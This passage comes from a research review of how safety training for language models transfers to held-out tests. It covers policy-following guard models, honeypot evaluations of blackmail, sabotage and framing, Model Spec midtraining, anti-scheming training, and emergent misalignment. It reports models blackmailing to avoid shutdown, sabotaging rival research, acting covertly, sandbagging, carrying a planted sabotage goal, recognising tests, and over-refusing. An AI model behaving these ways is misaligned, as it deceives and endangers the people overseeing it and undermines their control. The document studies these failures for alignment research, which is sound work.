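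UniGuard scores an average of 45 points higher than Qwen3Guard-0.6B, the model it started from. Much of this gain may come from flagging more cases. On ATBench and PolicyGuardBench, UniGuard scores no higher than 66.7, the score a model would get by flagging everything on an evenly split benchmark. GuardNet barely beat the same baseline. UniGuard's rates of missed violations and false alarms would show how much better it distinguishes violations from acceptable cases.

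Pham and colleagues also added training data based on policies from PolicyGuardBench's own training set:

| | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policies | 66.40 | 64.78 | 74.93 |
| With the policies | 66.54 | 70.26 | 75.32 |
| Gain | 0.14 | 5.48 | 0.39 |

The paper's explanation is that the added policies belong to the same domain as the PolicyGuardBench test. With DynaBench as the held-out test, the transfer ratio is 0.07 and the reuse share is 0.93. Scores on DynaBench may have had little room to improve, since even GPT-5.2 scored only 2 points above UniGuard. But the result provides no evidence that training on one collection of policies taught the guard to interpret policies in general.

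Pham and colleagues claim that UniGuard generalises better across the formats they studied, but they explicitly don't claim that it is robust to entirely new policies or safety domains.

### Checking whether the guard reads the policy

A guard model can do well on an unseen policy without using it, because most safety policies ban much the same things. One way to check whether the model uses the policy is to remove only the rule that a case violates, which changes the correct verdict from unsafe to safe.

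Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran this check on three models in *LPG*. DynaGuard-8B, trained to apply user-defined policies, changed its verdict correctly in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, did so in 82% when it reasoned step by step first. The two had similar F1 scores with the full policy, so ordinary testing would have missed this difference. Shuffling the order of the rules, which shouldn't affect the verdicts, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

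Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found the same weakness more widely and call it "rule blindness". Deleting, shuffling or replacing the rule left detection accuracy unchanged for every guard they tested. Some of those guards never receive the rule, so changing it couldn't affect them. But LPG, the guard Li and colleagues built to tie each verdict to a specific rule, does receive it. LPG cited the right rule 91% to 95% of the time, yet its verdicts barely changed when a permissive rule replaced the right one.

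Results on DynaBench can't rule out this problem. Sadhu and colleagues trained a simple word-count classifier with no access to the policy, and it reached an AUC of 0.982 on DynaBench, which shows that the conversations alone are enough to predict nearly all the labels. The classifier was trained on DynaBench's own examples, however, so its score doesn't prove that guards that weren't trained on DynaBench used the same shortcut.

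A better test crosses policies with cases, as in this invented example:

| | Story featuring wine | Story featuring steak |
|---|---|---|
| Policy banning alcohol | Barred | Allowed |
| Policy banning meat | Allowed | Barred |

If each story is judged under two policies that require opposite verdicts, a guard that ignores the policy is right exactly half the time. Sadhu and colleagues built a benchmark this way and found that the fast detectors failed, but step-by-step reasoning overcame the problem.

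### How different does a policy have to be?

A reworded policy is still the same specification, so it is a weak test of whether a model can apply a new one. A new combination of familiar rules is a slightly stronger test, and CoSAlign's held-out risks are stronger still because they add a topic. Even holding out an entire rulebook may not show that a model can apply unseen rules. *PolicyMem* (2026) describes a guard trained on four safety taxonomies and tested on a fifth, with each of the five held out in turn. The guard still separated safe from unsafe cases well after the researchers removed the fifth taxonomy's rules from its memory, so it can't have been applying those rules. The taxonomies evidently have enough in common that knowledge of four covers much of the fifth.

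The most informative held-out policies are those that make the right answer different from the one models would give without the policy. A ban on alcohol in stories does this because models normally consider stories containing alcohol harmless. So does a policy that permits something models usually refuse. Researchers can also rerun each test with the policy removed or replaced by its opposite. If the verdicts stay the same when they should change, the model isn't applying the policy, however unfamiliar its text.

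Jiang and colleagues' reward model followed explicit permission well but mostly treated unmentioned categories as banned. It flagged 84.3% of answers that violated one category of a strict policy. That rate fell by 70.8 percentage points when the policy explicitly permitted the category, but by only 12.5 points when the policy left it out. Treating omitted categories as banned is a mistake if the policy is a complete list of what is barred, though many operators would prefer it as a default.

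### Safety or instruction-following?

Following an unseen policy is a form of instruction-following, so a system that does it is only as safe as the policy. Jiang and colleagues show their model correctly applying a policy that forbids refusals. They also gave it policies that both banned and permitted the same content, where a cautious system would follow the ban. For violence, the model flagged 94.6% of violating answers under the ban alone, 0.6% under the permission alone, and 31.9% under both.

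To limit this risk, Zhang and colleagues propose that only authorised users be allowed to write policies, and that the model's provider review each one before it takes effect. They also tested CoSAlign on four ordinary safety benchmarks with a plain system prompt. Llama's average share of safe responses was 98.7% both before and after training, so learning to follow permissive policies did not make its default behaviour noticeably less safe on those tests.

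General skill at following instructions isn't enough either. Training GPT-4o not to refuse requests lowered its score on unseen safety policies from 0.212 to 0.142, but barely changed its score on a general conversation and instruction-following test, from 9.03 to 8.98 out of 10. That training rewarded compliance with harmful requests, so it may have taught the model to disregard safety rules in particular.

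Good results on policies absent from training are evidence that an operator's rules will affect a model's behavior without retraining. Harmlessness also depends on how the model behaves when the policy is missing, contradictory or written by someone with bad intentions, so these results aren't evidence of it.

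## Does training on scenarios like the test improve behaviour elsewhere?

A policy in the prompt helps only if it covers the situation. A model working alone with email and other tools may have an opportunity to misbehave that no operator foresaw, and its behaviour then depends on what it learned in training. Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of training Claude models for these situations, and checked the results on both honeypots and a broader test.

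### Three temptations and a wider audit

The main tests are three sets of honeypot evaluations:

| Honeypot | The harmful option |
|---|---|
| Blackmail | Threaten to reveal someone's secret to prevent a shutdown |
| Research sabotage | Sabotage a competing AI's research |
| Framing | Frame a user for serious crimes in pursuit of goals such as wealth or power |

In one blackmail scenario, the model's goal is to serve American interests. It reads in company emails that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. One model wrote that using the affair was an ethical grey area, but that the stakes were high enough to justify it.

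Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the 2025 study that introduced the blackmail test, deliberately gave models no way to achieve their goals except blackmail. Claude Opus 4 resorted to it in up to 96% of runs. Models preferred an ethical route when they had one, so the rates describe behaviour without that option and don't estimate how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

The second test is an automated alignment assessment. One AI model, the auditor, acts out a wide range of situations with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcripts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a version with about 400 starting instructions. One has the auditor pose as the user of a coding tool who gradually turns out to be running a drug lab. Another has it argue about ethics until the model agrees to copy itself to an outside server. The overall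 score for "misaligned behavior" covers both helping people do harm and doing harm unprompted.

Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or on their base models. Anthropic finished pretraining both models (training them on a huge body of general text) before it published the blackmail study, so that text could not have described the study's scenario. A newer model might choose not to blackmail Kyle simply because it recognises the scenario. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran two of the published scenarios a few times each on four models from three developers, and found that the models consistently rejected the harmful option. It concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios.

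### Training on near-copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on scenarios built like the honeypots. In one of these, the model runs a boat-repair service and faces replacement by a rival system, and staff emails suggest tampering with the rival's diagnostics. A judge model removed every transcript in which the assistant gave in to temptation. That left about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

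Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these examples cut its average rate of misbehaviour on the three honeypots only from 22% to 15%. This was surprising because every example showed an assistant turning down a very similar temptation. Selecting examples with the preference model, which supplies the reward in Anthropic's ordinary training, worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think that this model, like Claude at the time, was poor at identifying good behaviour in such a setting.

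They then worked on the answers. While Claude was writing them, they added an instruction to the prompt, and they deleted it before training. The best version told Claude to admit uncertainty, to act openly and within the rules, and to argue against rules it found unjust while leaving the final decision to humans. The assistant made the same choice as before, but it now spent more of its answer explaining why the alternative was wrong. (The explanation was part of the visible answer, since the training data contained no hidden reasoning.)

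With these answers, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. Increasing the dataset to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the gain from better answers.

### Advice, documents and stories

In the next dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. In an example that Kutasov and colleagues picked at random, a power grid's automated defences need human approval before they affect more than 10% of the network. The grid's security architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%, because attacks now move faster than the approvals. Claude, which has no tools in this conversation and nothing to gain, declines to name a number. It says that the decision belongs with the operations team, management and perhaps regulators, and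 suggests ways to speed up approval without removing it.

Three million tokens of such advice did as well on the honeypots as 85 million tokens of look-alike scenarios:

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Look-alikes, ordinary answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Look-alikes, answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
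| The same, larger dataset | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The introduction to the study gives the last result as zero, but the later comparisons imply about 1%.

To write the advice, Claude drafted a user's request, reviewed and rewrote it, and answered it with an extra instruction in the prompt. It then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that section. Skipping the rewrite of the request raised misbehaviour to 2%, a rise within the margin of error. When Claude left the answer as first written, misbehaviour rose to 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

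The constitution documents and the stories resemble the test even less. Kutasov and colleagues generated documents about the constitution in the style of ordinary pretraining material, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. They also generated fiction about AIs that behave well. They trained a base model on this text and then on a small set of general chat transcripts. The best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and results were still improving with dataset size at 350 million tokens.

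The 19% isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table. It covers only blackmail, and it comes from models that started at 65%, probably because they had had little other safety training. Relative to the starting rates, the documents and stories cut misbehaviour by 71%, compared with about 95% for the advice and 32% for the look-alikes with ordinary answers.

None of the stories was written to address blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues explain why the stories help by pointing to a gap in the safety training of the Claude 4 models, which consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They suggest that in situations this training didn't cover, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts like the AIs in the fiction it was trained on. In an experiment that supports this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably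 more on a research-sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chat-based training on harmful requests. The model never needed the tools, and the requests stayed the same. Honeypot scores then improved faster, although the effect was small.

The benefit of the documents also lasted through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small model, three of them with constitution documents, and then trained all four for harmlessness. The versions that started out better behaved remained so relative to the others.

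### One test in two roles

The honeypots are a trained specification in the look-alike experiments, but they are much closer to a held-out one in the advice and document experiments. A score of 1% after look-alike training shows that the model has learned to resist this kind of temptation in this kind of story, while the same score after advice training shows that something it learned in conversation also guides how it uses tools.

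The advice result includes a model trained directly on the held-out property, which is the control needed to calculate a transfer ratio. Direct training reduced misbehaviour by about 21 percentage points, and training on advice reduced it by about the same amount with one twenty-eighth of the data. By this measure, nearly all of the available gain transferred.

The automated assessment can test both datasets because it resembled neither. Kutasov and colleagues ran it on models trained on the 30-million-token and 85-million-token look-alike datasets and on the advice model. They report that look-alike training "did not improve performance", while the advice model had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. If the gain on the assessment was close to zero, the look-alikes' reuse share was close to 1. A more exact figure would mean little, because the assessment averages over many situations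 in which a given fault can't appear.

That averaging could also hide an improvement. A model that only got better at resisting temptation would not improve in the many situations where a user asks for help with a crime. But the advice model was tested on the same situations and still did better overall, so its training must have improved more than the look-alikes did.

The constitution documents passed a similar check. They improved scores on every measure in a lighter version of the assessment, including one for admirable behaviour, on which a model that had merely become passive would be unlikely to do well.

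### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on the look-alike scenarios. When Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 about 52,000 honeypot prompts from the three sets, it took a deceptive action only twice. Yet Kutasov and colleagues report that, in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models, none of which had look-alike training. They see this as the same pattern they found in their experiments.

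The system card complicates that reading, because Sonnet 4.5 also improved elsewhere:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 compared with Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's three honeypots | Harmful actions almost eliminated |
| Automated assessment, overall misaligned behaviour | More than 50% better |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests of self-preservation | 1.9 times less frequent |

The Institute tested an early version of the model. The improvement is greatest on the tests closest to the look-alike scenarios, as property overlap would predict, but roughly halving a problem elsewhere is also a large gain. The look-alikes may have contributed little to the gain elsewhere, because for this model Anthropic also rebuilt its training against harmful requests. The comparison with later models has the same weakness, because Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in much more than their honeypot training.

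Sonnet 4.5 also lacked the protection that made the experiments clean. Its training data included web pages from as late as July 2025, and Anthropic had introduced the blackmail test with the Claude 4 models that May, so the data may have included descriptions of the test. On scenarios resembling its training ones, its responses expressed suspicion of a test more than 80% of the time. Haiku 4.5 had an almost perfect record on the honeypots, but Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* says the company didn't trust the result, for a similar reason.

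*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check, using 35 workplace scenarios across seven industries that neither Anthropic nor the models had seen. Like the honeypots, each scenario contains a threat to the AI's interests and an opportunity to act on it, but it leaves out the artificial deadline. Over 25 runs of each scenario per model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 7.0% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.2%.

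So Sonnet 4.5, which had two failures in 52,000 prompts, failed about one time in 14 on new scenarios with a similar structure. Part of the difference may come from the grading, because the judge in *AM-Bench* used a separate rubric for each scenario and sometimes mistook neutral phrases for malicious ones. But the same judge found almost nothing wrong with Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.5 still had the third-lowest failure rate of the ten models tested, and the highest was 62.1%. Zhang and colleagues didn't test Sonnet 4, so their results can't show how much Sonnet 4.5 improved on it.

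### Distance from the test or quality of the answers?

It would be easy to conclude from all this that training data should look as little like the test as possible. The experiments don't isolate that factor, because the datasets also differ in how Claude produced the answers, and on the honeypots the answers seem to have mattered more:

| | Weaker answers | Better answers |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike scenarios | 15% | 1–3% |
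| Advice to users | 19% | about 1% |

Both kinds of scenario worked with good answers, and neither did much without them. The columns don't match exactly, because the weaker advice answers already had an extra instruction, which was the only improvement in the better look-alike answers.

The automated assessment is stronger evidence that distance matters. Although the larger look-alike dataset had good answers and reduced honeypot misbehaviour to about 1%, it didn't improve results on the assessment. But only the advice answers had been rewritten against the constitution, and the advice requests drew on many of its sections, so the advice data was probably more varied as well as more carefully written. To separate these explanations, someone would need to rewrite the look-alike answers in the same way and rerun the assessment.

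By a strict definition, the honeypots weren't fully held out from the advice experiment either. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets and judged them largely by honeypot scores, so those scores influenced the choice of training data. The advice data also targeted the fault underlying the honeypot failures. Claude started from a summary of the problem, that the model would take extreme action to advance its own interests, and selected principles from the constitution that seemed relevant. It is impressive that good behaviour transferred from giving advice to taking action, but the advice and the honeypots both concern whether a good goal justifies breaking rules or evading oversight.

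The assessment is better separated from the training, but Kutasov and colleagues used an older version of it for this comparison. In the version that Anthropic describes for Sonnet 4.5, Claude models act as both auditor and judge. If the older version did the same, there may be some grader overlap, because Claude rewrote the advice to match its own reading of the constitution, and a Claude judge might favour a model that explains its values in that style. Anthropic also ran a version on Sonnet 4.5 with auditors and judges from three developers. Running that version on the experimental models would settle whether grader overlap affected the result.

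One company ran all the experiments, mostly on small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers' models may respond differently. They also acknowledge that the honeypots and the assessment cover a finite set of failures. Later case studies by Anthropic found leading models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying the labels used to monitor other AIs, and coaching whistleblowers, none of which a blackmail rate of zero would have ruled out.

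### When to train on the test

For a narrow problem, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak, Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on the tested behaviour, using exactly the cases that matter. But they see blackmail as one symptom of a broader failure, and training on the symptom can remove it without fixing the cause.

A specific jailbreak and a general weakness may each first appear as one bad score, so the test alone can't show which problem a developer has. To diagnose theirs, Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic's later training was accidentally rewarding blackmail. They rejected the idea because behaviour improved during that training, even in the model without special preparation. The remaining explanation was the gap in safety training, which would affect any task with tools. The aircraft network's faulty "weak left" advice, by contrast,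 was a narrow problem.

Direct training also makes the test less useful for detecting wider problems. Before the look-alike training, Anthropic could tell from a high blackmail rate that something was wrong with how its models behaved as agents. Afterwards, the rate would probably stay low even if the wider problem remained. A developer who trains on a test like this one therefore needs another test, unlike the training scenarios, to detect such problems.

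## Do broader forms of alignment training pass tests they were not built for?

Anthropic's advice dataset reduced misbehaviour on honeypots that it didn't resemble. Three other projects aimed for good behaviour that carries over to unfamiliar tests. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification before fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as truthfulness and fairness. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) and Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) both describe the third project, which trained two OpenAI models against covert action, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task.

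| | Training | Held-out test | What the two share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec midtraining | Documents about a specification, then short conversations | An email agent learns that it may be replaced | The subject of self-preservation | Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% on one model and from 54% to 7% on another |
| Beneficial traits | Conversations in 12 fields, rewarded for 15 traits | 53 separately built evaluations | Broad traits such as honesty | Scores rose on 44 of the 53, by 9.1 points on average over all 53 |
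| Covert action | Scenarios that tempt a model to break rules secretly | 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments | The ban on covert action | Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% on o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% on o4-mini |

### Identical examples, different values

Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues used it to train a model on documents that teach a Model Spec, a written account of how a model should behave and why. Fine-tuning examples often fit several explanations, and the documents are meant to help the model learn the right one.

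In a toy experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1-8B were each trained on documents about a different Model Spec, then on the same conversations expressing cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American culture. The copy trained on the affordability spec then preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the other gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

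The fine-tuning examples never mentioned art or politics, but the documents discussed the values being tested. The experiment therefore shows that documents can determine how a model generalizes from ambiguous examples, but not that a model can work out a value nobody has described to it.

There is also a simpler explanation to rule out. Documents that praise American culture might make a model pro-American without any help from the cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and calculated how much the combination adds beyond its parts. If *T* is how strongly a model expresses the value, the extra effect is:

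*T*(documents and cheese) − *T*(documents only) − *T*(cheese only) + *T*(neither)

The effect was clearly positive in six of twelve cases, marginal in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. On Llama it appeared for the American value but not for affordability. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the original materials and trained each model once, so the mixed results may partly reflect differences in method. Still, the toy result depends on the model more than the original experiment suggests.

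The agentic result is stronger evidence. The Model Spec covered self-preservation, including how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends don't excuse harmful means. The fine-tuning data consisted of single questions and answers. The test came from Anthropic's agentic misalignment study, and its harmful options included leaking data and endangering an employee. It tested a principle taught in the documents, but the tools, task length and temptation were new.

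Midtraining accounted for much of the improvement on Qwen2.5-32B but little of it on Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on answers that included reasoning about the specification, cut misbehaviour from 68% to 48% on Qwen2.5-32B. On Qwen3-32B it cut misbehaviour from 54% to 14%, and adding midtraining reduced it by only another 7 points. With enough fine-tuning data, both approaches brought Qwen3-32B's misbehaviour close to zero, and Li, Wichers and colleagues say harder tests are needed to tell the approaches apart.

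They also compared ways of writing the specification. Some models given only a bare list of rules reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with detailed sub-rules added, and 2% with explanations of the values behind the rules. The two longer versions were the same length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference between them.

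Baines and colleagues reproduced the main agentic result, then replaced some fine-tuning answers with answers that violated the specification. These are the misbehaviour rates for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Share of conflicting answers | Fine-tuning only | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 6% |
| 2% | 65% | 31% |

Midtraining still helped when 2% of the answers conflicted, but at 20% the midtrained model misbehaved 67% of the time, as often as a model with no alignment training. Qwen3 reached its starting rate of misbehavior only when 80% of the answers conflicted.

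### Fifteen traits and 53 evaluations

Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations written to call for one of 15 traits. In one conversation, a warehouse manager wants brighter lights on 620 robots before a VIP visit, which would mean updating their firmware while most are working. Answers earn more reward if they limit the update to a few idle robots and plan for failure. A comparison model received the same amount of training on ordinary data only.

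The score rose from 0.406 to 0.607, or 20 points, on new conversations testing seven of the traits. The average gain on the 53 independent evaluations was 9.1 points. Dividing the second gain by the first gives a transfer ratio of about 0.45, which is rough because the evaluations use different scales and start from different levels. Scores improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 of the 53 evaluations and declined significantly on three.

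Two further training runs held out whole subjects. One excluded health and science from the added conversations, and the model still improved on health and mental health evaluations. The other used only health conversations, and the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by 11.3 points on average. In one of those evaluations, the model faces coding problems it can pass only by cheating, and its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

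Rewarding the traits improved seven of ten representative evaluations. When the researchers kept the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, none of the ten improved significantly, so exposing the model to difficult situations wasn't enough to produce the gains.

The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Among prompts that both models answered, the trait-trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals don't explain most of the gain. The added refusals are still a drawback, since everyday users would see nearly twice as many.

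Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations may share underlying traits with the training. For example, an evaluation of deception and a reward for truthfulness look different, but both depend on honesty. They regard this overlap as part of their hypothesis that a few broad tendencies govern many kinds of good behaviour. However, their experiments held out subjects and formats while training on all 15 traits. A more direct test of the hypothesis would leave truthfulness and the traits closest to it out of training, then measure deception.

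The gain was smaller on the 16 of 53 evaluations that draw on data from actual use, averaging 3.6 points. This implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The two groups test different things, so the comparison isn't clean, but a developer predicting behaviour in use should expect a gain closer to 3.6 points.

### New scenarios for a familiar rule

The covert-action project used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall a written specification and reason about it before acting. The first rule of the project's specification forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Other rules require the model to report violations, assume the worst when unsure, and reject all excuses, including the greater good.

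Training covered one kind of covert behaviour, secretly breaking rules. The evaluations added sabotage, cheating on tasks, and deliberately doing badly on tests, in settings from software projects to company offices. Different researchers built them using different methods. Although the situations were new and varied, the specification already prohibited nearly everything the evaluations measured. The result is good evidence that a model can apply a general rule beyond its training examples, but much weaker evidence about harms that the rule doesn't mention, such as openly helping a user commit fraud.

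The independence is also limited. According to OpenAI, the two organisations shared both the training data and the test data, so test scores could have guided the training.

Here again, the improvement was smaller on realistic conversations. Training removed about 97% of o3's covert actions in the staged evaluations. On conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, deception, such as the model claiming to have fixed code when it hadn't, fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a 55% reduction. OpenAI warns that the two measurements use different methods and says it doesn't fully understand the gap.

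One possible reason is that the models recognise the staged tests. After training, o3 mentioned being evaluated in 4.5% of runs, up from 2.3%, and o4-mini did so in 5.5%, up from 0.9%. Apollo Research also edited o3's reasoning and found that thoughts about being tested made covert action less likely.

o3's stated suspicions that it was being tested can't explain the whole improvement. Even if o3 would otherwise have acted covertly in every run where it mentioned a test, that would account for only 4.5 of the 12.6 points by which covert actions fell. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and these figures don't measure how often that happened.

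Most of the alignment training's effect lasted when o4-mini was trained further on skills such as coding. Its covert action rate rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. In another experiment, the researchers first gave o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then applied the same alignment training. o4-mini mostly stopped pursuing this goal, but testers who searched harder still found cases where the model pursued it.

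### A shipping clerk with two possible motives

Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, so that they could control exactly what a model had read, seen demonstrated and never seen. In this task, called Dispatch, the clerk can either follow a charter, which gives each voyage to a qualified crew that has had less work recently, or pick the cheapest crew.

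Suppose two crews qualify. One has made two voyages this year and charges 900 coins, and the other has made nine and charges 600. The clerk would choose the first crew if following the charter and the second if seeking profit. If the first crew charged only 500 coins, the clerk would choose it either way, so the choice would not show the clerk's reasons.

The models first read up to a billion tokens of documents about clerks with one motive or the other. After general instruction training, they learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both motives gave the same answer. The test then used cases where the motives disagreed. In a second version, 2% of the examples, 164 in all, favoured the motive that the model had *not* read about. These are the results for GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, after 190 million tokens of documents:

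| Documents described | Fine-tuning examples | Test choices that followed the documents |
|---|---|---|
| The charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| The charter | 2% favoured profit | 13% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favoured the charter | 46% |

The first and third rows support the central claim of Model Spec midtraining, that documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. The other two rows show how easily later data can change this. Asking the models about their values wouldn't have revealed the problem, because both charter-trained models knew the charter and endorsed it about equally often, but one followed it 90% of the time and the other 13%.

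The ambiguous examples, 98% of the data, favour neither motive, so the other 2% did not have to outweigh them. With the conflicting examples included, "pick the cheapest crew" fits all 8,192 examples, while the charter fits only 98% of them. Fine-tuning rewards the rule that fits better, so it pushed the model to switch. This makes the result less surprising, but it is just as much of a problem for a developer whose data contains a few mistakes that all favour the same motive.

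A separate experiment tested whether reading about a rule is enough to make a model follow it. The charter has seven clauses that can decide an assignment, and fine-tuning demonstrated five of them without any conflicting examples. Models learned those five completely whether or not they had read about the charter. On the other two, which appeared only in the documents, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had read unrelated text. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 37% and 26%.

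Demonstrating the other five clauses brought compliance close to 100%. If demonstrating the last two would have done the same, the documents achieved about 42% of the possible gain on GLM and 15% on Gemma. The gains shrank further when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of these two clauses with general descriptions. Midtraining is most attractive for behaviour that developers can't demonstrate, but here it worked best when the documents contained demonstrations.

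A second invented setting produced a stranger result. Models read about "Python 4", a fictional programming language with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. Fine-tuning then demonstrated four rules and left out four others. The figures show how often models used the rules when a problem called for them:

| Model | Demonstrated rules, before → after | Other rules, before → after |
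|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 16% → 83% | 48% → 9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 39% → 88% | 60% → 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 76% → 91% | 75% → 50% |

Learning half the language from examples made the models use the other half less. Perhaps the example solutions, none of which used the missing rules, taught the models to write code without them. The documents still had some effect, since models that hadn't read them almost never used the missing rules.

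Baines and colleagues acknowledge that they used few model families, trained most versions only once, and based their methods on public descriptions that may lag behind what leading companies do. Dispatch is also a simple task with rather arbitrary rules. For example, a preference for crews with fewer voyages does not imply the charter's final tie-break, a lower registry number. The principles in a real specification support one another, so learning some of them might help a model infer the rest. Dispatch was built to exclude such inferences, which makes the experiment cleaner but may make transfer look harder than it is.

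OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports an earlier negative result from a more realistic pipeline. OpenAI trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, a second copy on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training.

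On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies scored in the expected order. On most chat evaluations, the two trained on documents about AI did about equally well, whichever kind of AI the documents described. On agentic tests, the average scores of all three were indistinguishable. In Anthropic's experiments, training on stories did lower misbehaviour, but the stories were used alongside documents about a constitution, and the later reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness. The training after midtraining may therefore matter as much as the documents.

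### Measuring distance inside the model

People judge how far a test is from the training by comparing topics and formats, but a model may group things differently. The best evidence on this comes from training that makes models worse. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, begins to misbehave on unrelated questions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that they could predict which questions it would affect most before the training took place:

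1. They ran the original model on the training prompts, recorded its activations (the numbers it computes internally) at a middle layer, and averaged them to find a centre.
2. They recorded the activations for 822 test prompts in the same way. A prompt's distance was 1 minus the cosine similarity between its activations and the centre, so prompts that the model represents similarly had a small distance.
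3. They trained the model on the bad examples and had another model score its answers to the test prompts for harm.
4. They sorted the prompts by distance, averaged them in groups of up to 20, and compared distance with harm.

The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance grew. Before the training it averaged −0.07, so the nearby prompts weren't simply easier to answer harmfully.

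The correlation for single prompts would be weaker, because averaging over groups removes much of the noise. The main results use the layer with the best correlation, though many other layers showed the same pattern. In the three training sets of bad advice, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the centre, and they also leave more room for harmful answers. The fourth set, of insecure code, didn't have this confound.

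The format of the training data also affected how far misalignment spread. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment on the standard questions by an average of 52.5%, even though the content was unchanged.

Good training data can even cause harm when a model represents different subjects similarly. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small models on sensible advice about choosing farm animals by sex. Misaligned answers to questions about gender equality among people rose from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%, while scores on general alignment tests barely changed. In a similar experiment on privacy, adding up to four times as much general safety data didn't reliably help. Adding good answers from the affected subject did, but this makes the failed test's subject part of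 the training.

If distance also predicted the spread of good behaviour, developers could estimate how much a test had in common with their training before running the test or the training. Li, Dai and colleagues studied only harmful examples and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers, while beneficial-trait training used reinforcement learning. Its health-only version substantially reduced cheating on code, which seems far from medicine, but nobody has reported how far apart the model represents the two.

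### Passing the standard test and failing near the old data

A test can be falsely reassuring if it is too similar to the safety training or too different from the data that made the model unsafe. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

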